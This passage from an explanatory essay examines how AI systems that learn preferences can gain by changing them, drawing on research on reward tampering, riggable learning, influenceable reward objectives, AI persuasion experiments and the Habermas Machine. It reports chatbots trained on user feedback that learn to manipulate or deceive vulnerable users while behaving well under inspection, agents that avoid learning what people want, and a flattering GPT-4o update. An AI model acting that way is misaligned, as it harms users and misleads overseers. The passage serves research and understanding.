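This condition is harder to meet when a programme changes preferences, because the reviewers may have learned the bad values themselves. If they would stop only 10 percent of bad programmes, the review is worth having only if it stops fewer than about 4 percent of good ones. The town therefore needs some people the programme has not influenced, such as outside reviewers, or parents who can send their children to a school that doesn't teach the course.

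Lock-in is a state in which present values are so entrenched that they are unlikely to be revised later. Laws that are hard to repeal can contribute to it. John and MacAskill's second chamber, for example, could protect future people from a short-sighted majority, but it could presumably also stop a later majority from repealing a policy it had learned was bad.

Education can entrench values without any special law. Porat finds it less objectionable to prevent a preference from forming than to change one that people already have, because nobody loses anything they wanted. But prevention is also a very effective way to entrench a mistake, since people who never acquire a different preference have less reason to object. The risk is greater with a curriculum that teaches children not to question its values than with a tobacco ban, because a generation that has never smoked can still read about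 cigarettes and vote to legalise them.

Keeping everything open to revision can also do harm. If each new majority can cancel the flood wall, the people it protects may drown before voters change their minds again. There is therefore a reasonable case for making some narrow protections hard to repeal, such as a rule that the town must maintain its flood defences or move people uphill. That rule would protect future residents from the river while leaving them free to decide what else they care about.

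## Why an AI system that learns preferences can gain by changing them

The council ran the course in order to change what residents wanted, so a resident who objected could ask who had authorised it. An AI system can shape preferences without anyone deciding that it should. Its engineers may only want it to give people what they like, but if it earns a higher score whenever people are satisfied, training can favour changing their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

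### How a system learns what people want

A programmer can write the reward function for a simple game by hand, because the rules already define the score. It is much harder to write one for being a helpful assistant. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe the usual trouble. The programmer writes a simple score, the system finds an easy way to raise it that nobody intended, and the programmer adds another requirement. Value learning replaces this guesswork with evidence from people, in roughly four steps:

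1. People show what they want, for example by clicking on things, rating answers or picking the better of two.
2. A program fits a reward function to this evidence, so that it can predict how people would rate things they haven't rated yet.
3. The system tries many ways of behaving, and training strengthens those that the reward function scores highly.
4. People use the system, and their reactions often become evidence for the next round.

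The people who supply the evidence in the second round of learning have been using the system since the first, and using it may have changed their preferences. If preferences never changed, each round would only make the system's estimate of them more accurate.

Suppose a music service earns a point whenever a listener finishes a song, and she finishes 6 out of 10. The service could raise this to 8 by finding songs that suit her better. Or it could play her so much of one undemanding style that she gets used to it and finishes 9. The second approach scores higher, and no one could tell from the score that her taste has changed.

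Researchers say such a service has an incentive to change its listener, meaning only that changing her would raise the score. The service need not intend to manipulate anyone.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) credits this argument partly to a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors. In the paper's example, a woman named Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it nags her about vegetables. It therefore soothes her, and eventually she orders fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the original request.

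### Early work on tampering and rigging

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies a broader problem. In reward tampering, a system inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward instead of doing the intended task. When it does this by influencing the feedback that trains its reward function, it is called feedback tampering. The paper mentions Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". If the hypothesis is true and the intended task is to serve useful content, these algorithms already tamper with their reward.

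In their analysis, a system has a reason to bring something about if it can do so and doing so would increase its reward. Alice's assistant meets both conditions, because it can calm her worries and she gives better ratings when she is calmer.

Armstrong and colleagues look at systems that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. They imagine a child who can't choose between banking and medicine and will adopt the career suggested by whichever parent she asks first. Her mother will say banking and her father will say medicine. Success as a banker is easy and gives a reward of 10, while success as a doctor gives only 1. Asking her mother reduces her reward by 1, whichever career she ends up with.

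| | Judged by the banker's goal | Judged by the doctor's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by either goal. But a child who maximises her final score asks her mother, because she then becomes a banker with 9 points, whereas her father's answer would make her a doctor with 1. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, meaning that the learner can act to push the result in a direction it can predict.

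An AI system that learns preferences can also gain by not finding out what people want. Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a small grid, with money in one direction and a stethoscope in the other. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor" if the agent had asked them which career to pursue, and it could then have earned at most 1 point. An agent that asked neither parent gave each career half weight, so it could walk to the money and credit itself with half of the banker's 10 points. The agent learned never to ask because this earned it more.

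A learner can still gain by changing the preferences it learns, even if it can't push the result in a predictable direction. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it earns its reward if the *other* colour wins. The chance of each goal is still one half, so the swap doesn't make either one more likely. But the program will choose to swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

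Armstrong and colleagues therefore want a learning process to be uninfluenceable, which means that the right reward function depends only on facts the learner can't alter. Suppose we tell a system to maximise whatever reward function somebody writes in an envelope in an hour's time. The system can then write one itself. They suggest telling it instead to maximise the reward function somebody *would* have written had we never switched it on, so that it gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

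But a system has to work out what somebody would have written, and its designers must settle in advance what counts as evidence. Armstrong and colleagues admit that a process people can still modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. The envelope also protects only the instructions. Alice came to want something different, without anyone else altering her instructions.

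### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues start from a standard model of decisions, the Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state and the system receives a reward. They add the person's "cognitive state", which is everything that affects how the person evaluates outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. The system's actions can change the person's cognitive state, and with it the reward function.

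In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob's feed can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. The scores for doing nothing come from an example in an appendix that they describe as mathematically identical.

| Score for one step | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's original preferences | +10 | −100 |
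| By his preferences as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob still has his original preferences when he sees it. Each later one scores 100. Over *n* steps, converting him therefore scores −100 + 100(*n* − 1), while leaving him alone scores 10*n*.

| Number of steps | Leave Bob alone | Convert Bob |
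|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The system gains by converting Bob once it plans more than two steps ahead. (A table in the paper's appendix gives the threshold as more than one step, which doesn't fit these numbers.) Over ten steps, the same conspiracy theories score −1,000 by Bob's original preferences and +1,000 by his new ones, so no plan is best by both sets of preferences.

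By Carroll and colleagues' definition, Bob's feed influences him if his cognitive state develops differently than it would have if the feed had taken no action (the inaction baseline). This definition includes side effects, so a system can have an incentive to influence people even if its score doesn't directly reward changing their minds.

### Eight ways to score somebody who changes

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give a system. In the formulas below, θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start, θₜ the state at step *t*, and θₙ the state at the end. *R*(θ, *t*) is the score a person in state θ would give to what happens at step *t*, and Σₜ means the sum over all steps. If the results are uncertain, the system maximises the average it expects.

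| Objective | What the system maximises | Why it seems attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ *R*(θₜ, *t*) | The person living through each moment judges it |
| Final reward | Σₜ *R*(θₙ, *t*) | People often judge better in hindsight |
| Initial reward | Σₜ *R*(θ₀, *t*) | The system gains nothing by replacing the judge |
| Natural shifts | Σₜ Σ *qₜ*(θ)*R*(θ, *t*), where *qₜ*(θ) is the chance of state θ at step *t* under inaction | People may still change as they would have done anyway |
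| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ *R*(θₜ, *t*), using only plans under which the person's states develop as they would under inaction | It forbids influence outright |
| Myopic reward | *R*(θₜ, *t*) for the current step alone | The system can't plan to profit from a later change |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ *R*(θ*, *t*) for one chosen state θ* | Somebody has identified the right preferences |
| Unanimous improvement | No single sum. Σₜ *R*(θ, *t*) must be at least as high as under inaction for every θ the person could reach | No version of the person ends up worse off by its own lights |

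The last objective also rules out a plan if another acceptable plan scores higher under at least one reward function and lower under none. Carroll and colleagues call this objective ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability."

They worked out what a system would do under each objective in several small examples. Besides Bob's case, these include one about Derek, who could become a poet, and one about a website that can serve either news or clickbait.

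| Objective | Bob | Derek | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | News |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
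| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Privileged, using the original state | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Unanimous improvement | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come closest to real-time reward, because users click according to what they want at that moment. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a robot helps somebody play the cooking game *Overcooked*. The player at first likes delivering soups but comes to enjoy whatever task she does most. Each soup needs three onions and only one delivery, so a player who likes carrying onions is easier to please. The robot can therefore raise its score by blocking the plates until she starts carrying onions instead. Her preference changes because the robot takes away an option, much as the fox in the fable stopped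 wanting the grapes he couldn't reach.

Real-time reward can even favour an influence that the person never wants. Suppose that in her ordinary state she scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. She prefers inaction in both states. But over three steps, leaving her alone gives a total of 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains by keeping her influenced because she then scores both options higher.

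Final reward makes conversion easier still, because it ignores the objections people had beforehand. The system gains by showing Bob even one conspiracy theory, since Bob judges it after his conversion and gives it 100. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots in which people compare finished answers. Unless its developers take special measures, a chatbot could win these comparisons by flattering the judges or hiding information. The objective matches any real training method only approximately, and the match depends on assumptions about who gives the feedback and when.

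### The poet who wished he hadn't

Judging everything by a person's original preferences seems simple, but it solves only part of the problem. The system no longer gains by converting Bob, because his original self scores every conspiracy theory at −100. It can still gain by influencing people if that is how they get what they originally wanted.

Carroll and colleagues adapted the example of Derek from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he never gets round to it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each further step at −10. Suppose his original self would give each of those steps +10 (an invented number). Ten steps of poetry are then worth 100 by the preferences he started with and −100 by the ones he has while writing. A system that maximises reward as judged by his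 initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

The natural-shifts objective doesn't help, because Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry without the assistant. The envelope has the same limitation, because it depends on what Derek would have written if nobody had switched the assistant on, which is that he wanted to be a poet. It prevents the assistant from influencing his instructions, but following them could still turn out badly for him.

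A system that optimizes initial reward can also hold people back. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user, Charlie, who at first approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages them, although Charlie might have come to question them on his own. Similarly, if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it will convert him again. This is a small, personal form of lock-in. Retraining the system on Bob's latest preferences may not end it, because if he is still a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

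Designers could instead pick the preferences they consider best and use those throughout, an approach called privileged reward. One old proposal is to use what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which resembles the purified preferences that Hausman came to doubt. Somebody would have to work out what those preferences are. Even a good choice would not rule out cases like Derek's, in which satisfying preferences destroys them.

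### Planning for one step or for a thousand

Another possible remedy, based on the table for Bob, is to stop the system from planning far ahead. A system that considers only one or two steps leaves him alone. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes longer to work, such as gradually winning someone's trust.

The website example shows why this isn't enough. Clickbait gets more clicks today but leaves readers disillusioned with the site. Suppose, using invented numbers, that clickbait scores 12 and news 10 with a reader who trusts the site, while clickbait scores 0 and news 4 with a reader who has lost trust. A system that looks one step ahead serves clickbait, because 12 is more than 10. A system that looks two steps ahead starts with news, because news twice scores 20, while clickbait followed by news scores 16. Its best plan is news followed by clickbait, which scores 22 because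 the reader's disappointment comes after the two steps the system counts.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a longer horizon could also lead a system to make people addicted because addiction serves its objective, but they don't claim that this happened at YouTube.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender may pick videos one at a time, predicting how long the user will stay on the site after each, but that prediction depends on what it will recommend later. Its engineers then collect data on the new recommendations, retrain the predictor and repeat. Carroll and colleagues point out that with accurate predictions and a stable environment, repeating this process leads to the same behaviour as planning for the whole visit. Real recommenders don't fully meet these conditions, and nobody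 had yet studied how much difference that makes.

Planning further ahead can strengthen or weaken a system's incentive to influence preferences. In one constructed case, the system gains from influence only if it plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead. In another, deliberately contrived case, it gains at every odd horizon but no even one.

Carroll and colleagues do prove one general result, for systems that maximise real-time reward. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

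- The world has a finite number of states, and chance plays no part in it.
- The person has two possible reward functions, and only a particular action by the system, in a situation it can reach, will switch the person from the original one to the other.
- The switch is permanent.
- After the switch, some way of behaving earns a higher average score per step in the long run than anything the system could do without it.

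If all of these hold, every best plan includes the switch once the horizon is long enough, because the system takes the loss from switching once and collects the gain at every later step. If the switch loses 1,000 points and then earns one extra point per step, the system recovers the loss after 1,000 steps. An assistant that somebody uses twenty times a day would recover it in fifty days.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he changes back when the system does nothing, but the same reasoning applies to him. The change also isn't necessarily bad, since a tutor that teaches a child to enjoy reading could meet every condition. Finally, the theorem is about the best possible plan, which a real system may never find in training.

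### What follows from such small examples

An invented example can disprove a general claim. Derek's case disproves the claim that a system will leave people's preferences alone as long as it serves their original ones. Carroll and colleagues use their examples the same way, to prove that each objective can fail. But because they chose the numbers, we can't learn from these examples how often real systems influence people or by how much.

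A defender of real-time reward could say that the numbers for Bob must be wrong. If conversion were terrible for him, his original self would have scored it far below −100, and the system would not have converted him. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could do the same. If the original Bob lowers his score to −10,000 so that conversion no longer raises the total reward over ten steps, the converted Bob can raise his own score until it does, and neither has a reason to stop. This is a good reply because adding the two Bobs' scores makes sense only if their points are worth the same. We had to make the same assumption about the 25 residents who changed their minds about the flood wall.

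They also give Bob's numbers to Diana, who is lying on the couch scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she is energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Many people who would object to converting Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana. But the two cases have the same actions, scores and changes of state, so any objective based only on these must treat them alike, and one that protects Bob from being converted also prevents the trainer from nudging Diana.

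This goes further than the other examples because it applies to objectives that nobody has proposed yet as well as to these eight. A designer could avoid the problem by giving the system more information, for instance that Bob's new views are false or that Diana had hired the trainer for this purpose. The model leaves out such information. It treats a new belief and a new preference alike, and it cannot directly represent a meta-preference, such as Diana's wish to be someone who exercises. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge both limits and doubt that designers could record everything relevant in practice.

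They also assume that we know every reward function a person could have and how the system's actions would change which one the person has. This helps their argument, because choosing an objective is hard even with that knowledge. But nobody has that knowledge about a real person, so a designer couldn't simply use one of the eight formulas.

### Only changes that every version of a person would accept

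Two of the objectives lead to safe behavior in all three cases in the table, but mostly because the system does nothing. The constrained objective rules out any influence, good or bad, so it is no use for a tutor or a therapy chatbot whose purpose is to change people.

Unanimous improvement allows a system to influence a person if every version of that person it could bring about would agree to the influence. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The system can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. Once in either career, Taylor would prefer it to the other, but would still choose the other over staying stuck. Taylor today would also choose either career over staying stuck. The rule therefore allows the system to encourage either one, but doesn't determine which.

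Each version only has to compare the plan with inaction, so the rule doesn't require us to compare one version's points with another's. This is an advantage over adding up scores, but the rule has the same weakness as the test that required approval both before and after a change. It would let a system nudge the man who would become a disappointed parent into having a child.

A more common complaint is that the rule forbids too much. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that it would often recommend inaction in real situations, because inaction always passes the test. Carroll and colleagues had already conceded that inaction may be the only option that passes, as it is for Bob and Diana. But Kanwal and Tran's reason is incomplete. Inaction also passes in Taylor's case, yet the rule rejects it there because both careers are better by every reward function.

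Their conclusion is still plausible, because every version of a person has a veto. If each version has a 90 percent chance of accepting a plan, independently of the others, the plan passes 81 percent of the time with two versions but only about 12 percent of the time with twenty. Real versions of one person would agree more often than this, but a single fanatical version can block a plan that all the others welcome.

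A more persuasive system also faces more vetoes, because it can bring about more versions of the people it affects. By contrast, when we treated the town's preferences as a range, more persuasive programmes left officials freer. It is sensible for a rule to restrict powerful systems more, but this makes the rule least useful where a system could do the most good. A tutor able to turn a bored pupil into a mathematician might also be able to turn her into someone who despises mathematics, and that version of her could veto the lessons.

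Carroll and colleagues suggest that if the rule permits only inaction, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That is good advice for Bob's feed, but many systems have no obvious way to do nothing. A news site has to put something on its front page, and in the clickbait example Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. If the site already served clickbait and its designers took that as the baseline, they would have to compare every improvement with clickbait, and readers who had come to like clickbait could block a switch to ordinary news.

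## What experiments show about AI systems changing people's views and wants

Carroll and colleagues showed that a system can gain by changing the people it serves, but their examples used invented people and scores. For this to happen in practice, AI systems have to be able to change people's views, and training has to reward them for it. Even then, people's beliefs might change without their wants changing. Researchers have good evidence that AI can change views, less evidence about what training rewards, and very little about whether people's wants change.

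### AI against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics, to show how much ratings would have changed without any attempt at persuasion.

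| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves, and had about eight paid hours to research them. The coaching showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations, but it did not make them significantly more persuasive.

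The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the experimenters limited its replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. Supplying claims seems to change beliefs, which is usually easier to justify than changing preferences. However, a council that used such a system could defend it as merely correcting people's mistakes only if it also checked the system's claims.

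In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more on average, and those who talked to canvassers gave about 7p more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The experiment is a small payment test, since giving cost the participants money. It doesn't show that they came to care more about children, because the experimenters told the AI to explain what donations achieve. Participants may just have learned that a few pence could do more good than they had thought.

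### What remains months later

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

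An effect of 1.9 points is small, but it came from a single conversation with a median length of 14 minutes, and many people talk to an AI assistant every day. If the effects of repeated conversations added up, ten conversations would have a total effect of 19 points, but later conversations might only renew the effect of the first and leave the total at 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the question of whether the effects add up to future research.

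*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and others in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. In 2026, Costello and others reported that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so this kind of persuasion does not depend on the claim being true.

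Hackenburg's experiments used models instructed to persuade. Ordinary conversation may change people's views much less. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) compared people who talked to a standard chatbot with people who only read fixed statements, and found no significant difference in how far their opinions moved. The average gap between the person's opinion and the chatbot's still shrank from about 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the chatbot's stated opinions shifted toward the person's.

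Help with writing may be a subtler influence than argument. People know that someone arguing with them wants to change their minds, but they may not expect a tool that edits their sentences to do so. Tomašev and colleagues also cite a randomised experiment from 2023, in which Maurice Jakesch and others had people write with a language model that favoured one side of an issue. Both the texts and the writers' own views shifted. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that models from several popular families slant texts on contested topics when they draft or improve them. Its simulations suggest that such slants can grow as people influence one another.

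Not every shift is bad, so we need a way to judge them. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls as a standard. It measured how 4,088 Americans' views on 65 policy questions changed after talking to language models, and compared this with how views on the same questions had changed in earlier polls. The two sets of changes were related. The polls are a better check than asking users whether they liked the result, because the AI had no influence on them. But organised discussion also shapes preferences, and the study shows only that the AI moved people in much the same way.

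### When training rewards approval

An AI system that can persuade people may not do so unless its training rewards the result. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes chatbots trained to earn good ratings from simulated users, who wanted things like emotional support or help with a booking. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this improved their ratings.

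This happened even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to such tactics. The chatbots learned to recognise those users and behaved well with everyone else. Such a small share can be enough when a chatbot can target its manipulation. Suppose manipulation gains one point with a vulnerable user and loses one point with anyone else. With 100 users, a chatbot that manipulated everyone would gain 2 points and lose 98, while one that manipulated only the 2 vulnerable users would gain 2 and lose none. An inspector who sampled ten conversations at random would have about an 82 percent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

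Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler. Because language models played the users, we can't tell how often real people would reward manipulation or whether it would change what they want.

A milder case involved real users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Trials with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something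 was slightly off.

The episode shows that users can give higher approval ratings to an agreeable model than to a helpful one, and that a company relying on those ratings can miss this. It doesn't show that the model changed anybody's preferences, since users who enjoy praise probably enjoyed it before the update.

### How much people change on their own

To find out whether an AI system changes what people want, researchers need to know how much people's answers would vary without it. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this for a hard moral choice by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in things like how many children depended on them, how long they had been waiting and how much they used to drink.

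The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would do so about 34 percent of the time over three sessions and 38 percent over five.

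People sometimes change their answers even when nobody is trying to change their minds. So if 10 out of 100 people gave a different answer after a month with an AI assistant, we couldn't say the assistant caused the changes without knowing how many would have changed anyway.

Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and found that models from sessions further apart agreed less. Some of the variation was probably noise, caused by tiredness or a lapse of attention, but noise should be about as large between neighbouring sessions as between distant ones. The result therefore suggests that some people's way of deciding drifted. Some of them came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them, or that they were bored.

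An AI system that learns only from choices can't tell these explanations apart. Its predictions are also less accurate for people who change. In the kidney study, prediction error was 5 to 16 percent higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. Rewarding a system for correct predictions may therefore give it an incentive to make people more predictable, a risk that Tomašev and colleagues mention.

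Their own paper contains a mathematical model of how an assistant might keep people's values from changing. A person's values move towards whatever suits her circumstances at a rate *w*, and towards the assistant's picture of her values at a rate *α*. The assistant updates that picture at a rate *λ*. If we ignore friends and chance, and her circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, their equations imply that her values settle at a distance of

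(*v*/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*)

behind what would suit her. Without the assistant, the distance is *v*/*w*. It doubles if the assistant influences her as fast as it learns about her (*α* = *λ*), and is five times as large if the influence is four times as fast.

Tomašev and colleagues chose these rates instead of measuring them, and the model assumes that there is a best set of values for any circumstances. But it suggests that if an assistant keeps a user's values from changing as much as they otherwise would, a before-and-after survey may show little change, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the assistant had no influence. They would need to compare the user with similar people who had no assistant, probably over years instead of minutes.

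### The Habermas Machine

The council could also use AI to help its residents agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system for this with 5,734 people in Britain. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. It works as follows:

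1. About five people each write a short private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible statements for the group.
3. A second model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. It repeats this several times to give the group a few statements to choose from.
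5. The members rank those statements themselves and privately criticise the winning one.
6. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the members rank these too. They then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Each question takes about 15 minutes, and the members never talk to each other. They rate their position on each question at the beginning and end of the session to show whether their views changed.

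When people approve a statement, the system may have found an agreement that already existed or helped to produce one. Suppose it proposes that our town should "protect homes by the river in stages, at a cost every household can afford". Many of the 60 residents who prefer the tax cut might sign this without changing their minds, because it describes something they already accept. If some of them came to prefer the wall after reading the statement, the system helped to produce the agreement.

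There is good evidence that the system finds agreement. Members preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The mediators were not professionals, but they had some training and could earn a bonus. Outside raters also found the system's statements clearer and more informative. Groups preferred statements from a version of the system that used their criticisms to statements from a version that ignored them, so people were not just rewarding their own effort.

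The statements also reflected minority opinions. People on the smaller side of an issue made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones.

But members' own positions moved too. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, and it rose by about eight points on average. When one person in a group of five crosses from the smaller side to the larger, this measure rises by 40 points, for instance from 20 (three against two) to 60 (four against one), so the average rise is equivalent to one such crossing in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 23 to 39 percent.

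The larger side gained members in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, and the smaller side in 20 to 26 percent. People said their view had stayed the same after 60 percent of discussions and had moved closer to the group's after 30 percent. They may have changed more than they realised, as drivers in Stockholm did.

### Was the agreement found or produced?

It was partly produced, since positions moved. The harder question is whether the members' reasons moved them or the system did.

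Tessler and colleagues also had 75 groups read and rate one another's opinions without a mediator, and these groups did not move closer together. The mediated statements therefore had an effect of their own, which depended on how the mediator put the opinions together. This rules out the most reassuring explanation, that people simply learned what their neighbours thought and adjusted.

The effect may not be limited to AI, since in an exploratory analysis, groups also converged when they preferred the human mediator's statement. Any statement written to win approval may move people towards it.

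The system might still have pushed groups in a particular direction. To check this, Tessler and colleagues held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them people tended to move the same way. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit did not change.

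Habermas would expect groups that reasoned well to reach similar conclusions, but a slant in the mediator they all shared could have led to the same pattern. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of a group's statements and the way its members' views moved. Their estimate was 0.11, with an uncertainty range of about −0.04 to 0.26, which is compatible with no effect but also with one large enough to matter. A stronger test would give some groups a mediator trained by somebody else and see whether those groups' views moved in the same direction.

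The system picks statements for the current round only, so it can't plan to change someone's mind now in order to benefit later. However, its predictions for the second round draw partly on criticisms that people wrote after reading the first drafts, by which point the drafts may already have influenced them. It also learned from the rankings of people who had just read the drafts, so a draft that persuaded its readers could rank as high as one that described their views accurately.

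Several critics question the goal of bringing people to agreement. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers built the system to bring people together and then treated convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas did not want deliberation organised around consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025) says in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the system gives humans a secondary role.

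Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because the process was fair. That is a reasonable defence of the statements, but it doesn't answer the complaint about convergence, because a group that understands its disagreement better has deliberated well even if nobody changes their mind. For example, in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), an AI assistant suggested better ways to phrase messages in political arguments. People's conversation partners rated the discussions more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents speak, but their policy positions stayed the same.

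Trust in the algorithm might also explain some of the approval. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raise this possibility in a letter that MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and some may have thought it more objective than it was. Researchers could test this by telling some groups that a person had written the same text.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that a system seeking approval from thousands of people might write short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in stages that people can inspect. They would also let participants see and correct the system's predictions about their preferences.

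Some evidence suggests that agreement can become vaguer when AI is involved, even without a mediator. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), groups that included AI agents sometimes converged strongly, but on more abstract and less informative wording. To an outsider, such a consensus can look like one that people reached by themselves.

In our town, 95 of the 100 residents might approve the statement "The town should take the future seriously". Supporters of the wall could read it as a reason to build, and supporters of the tax cut as a reason to save, so the council would still need to hold the vote.

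## Proposed limits on how AI systems may change preferences

An AI assistant that people use every day will probably influence what they want, even if nobody designed it to. Forbidding all influence would make tutors and therapy chatbots useless, so researchers have proposed limits that allow some changes and rule out others. To apply any of these limits, a designer has to compare the person's new preferences with a baseline, which might be her earlier preferences, the preferences she would have had without the system, or a standard that doesn't depend on what she wants.

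### Charging the system for moving people

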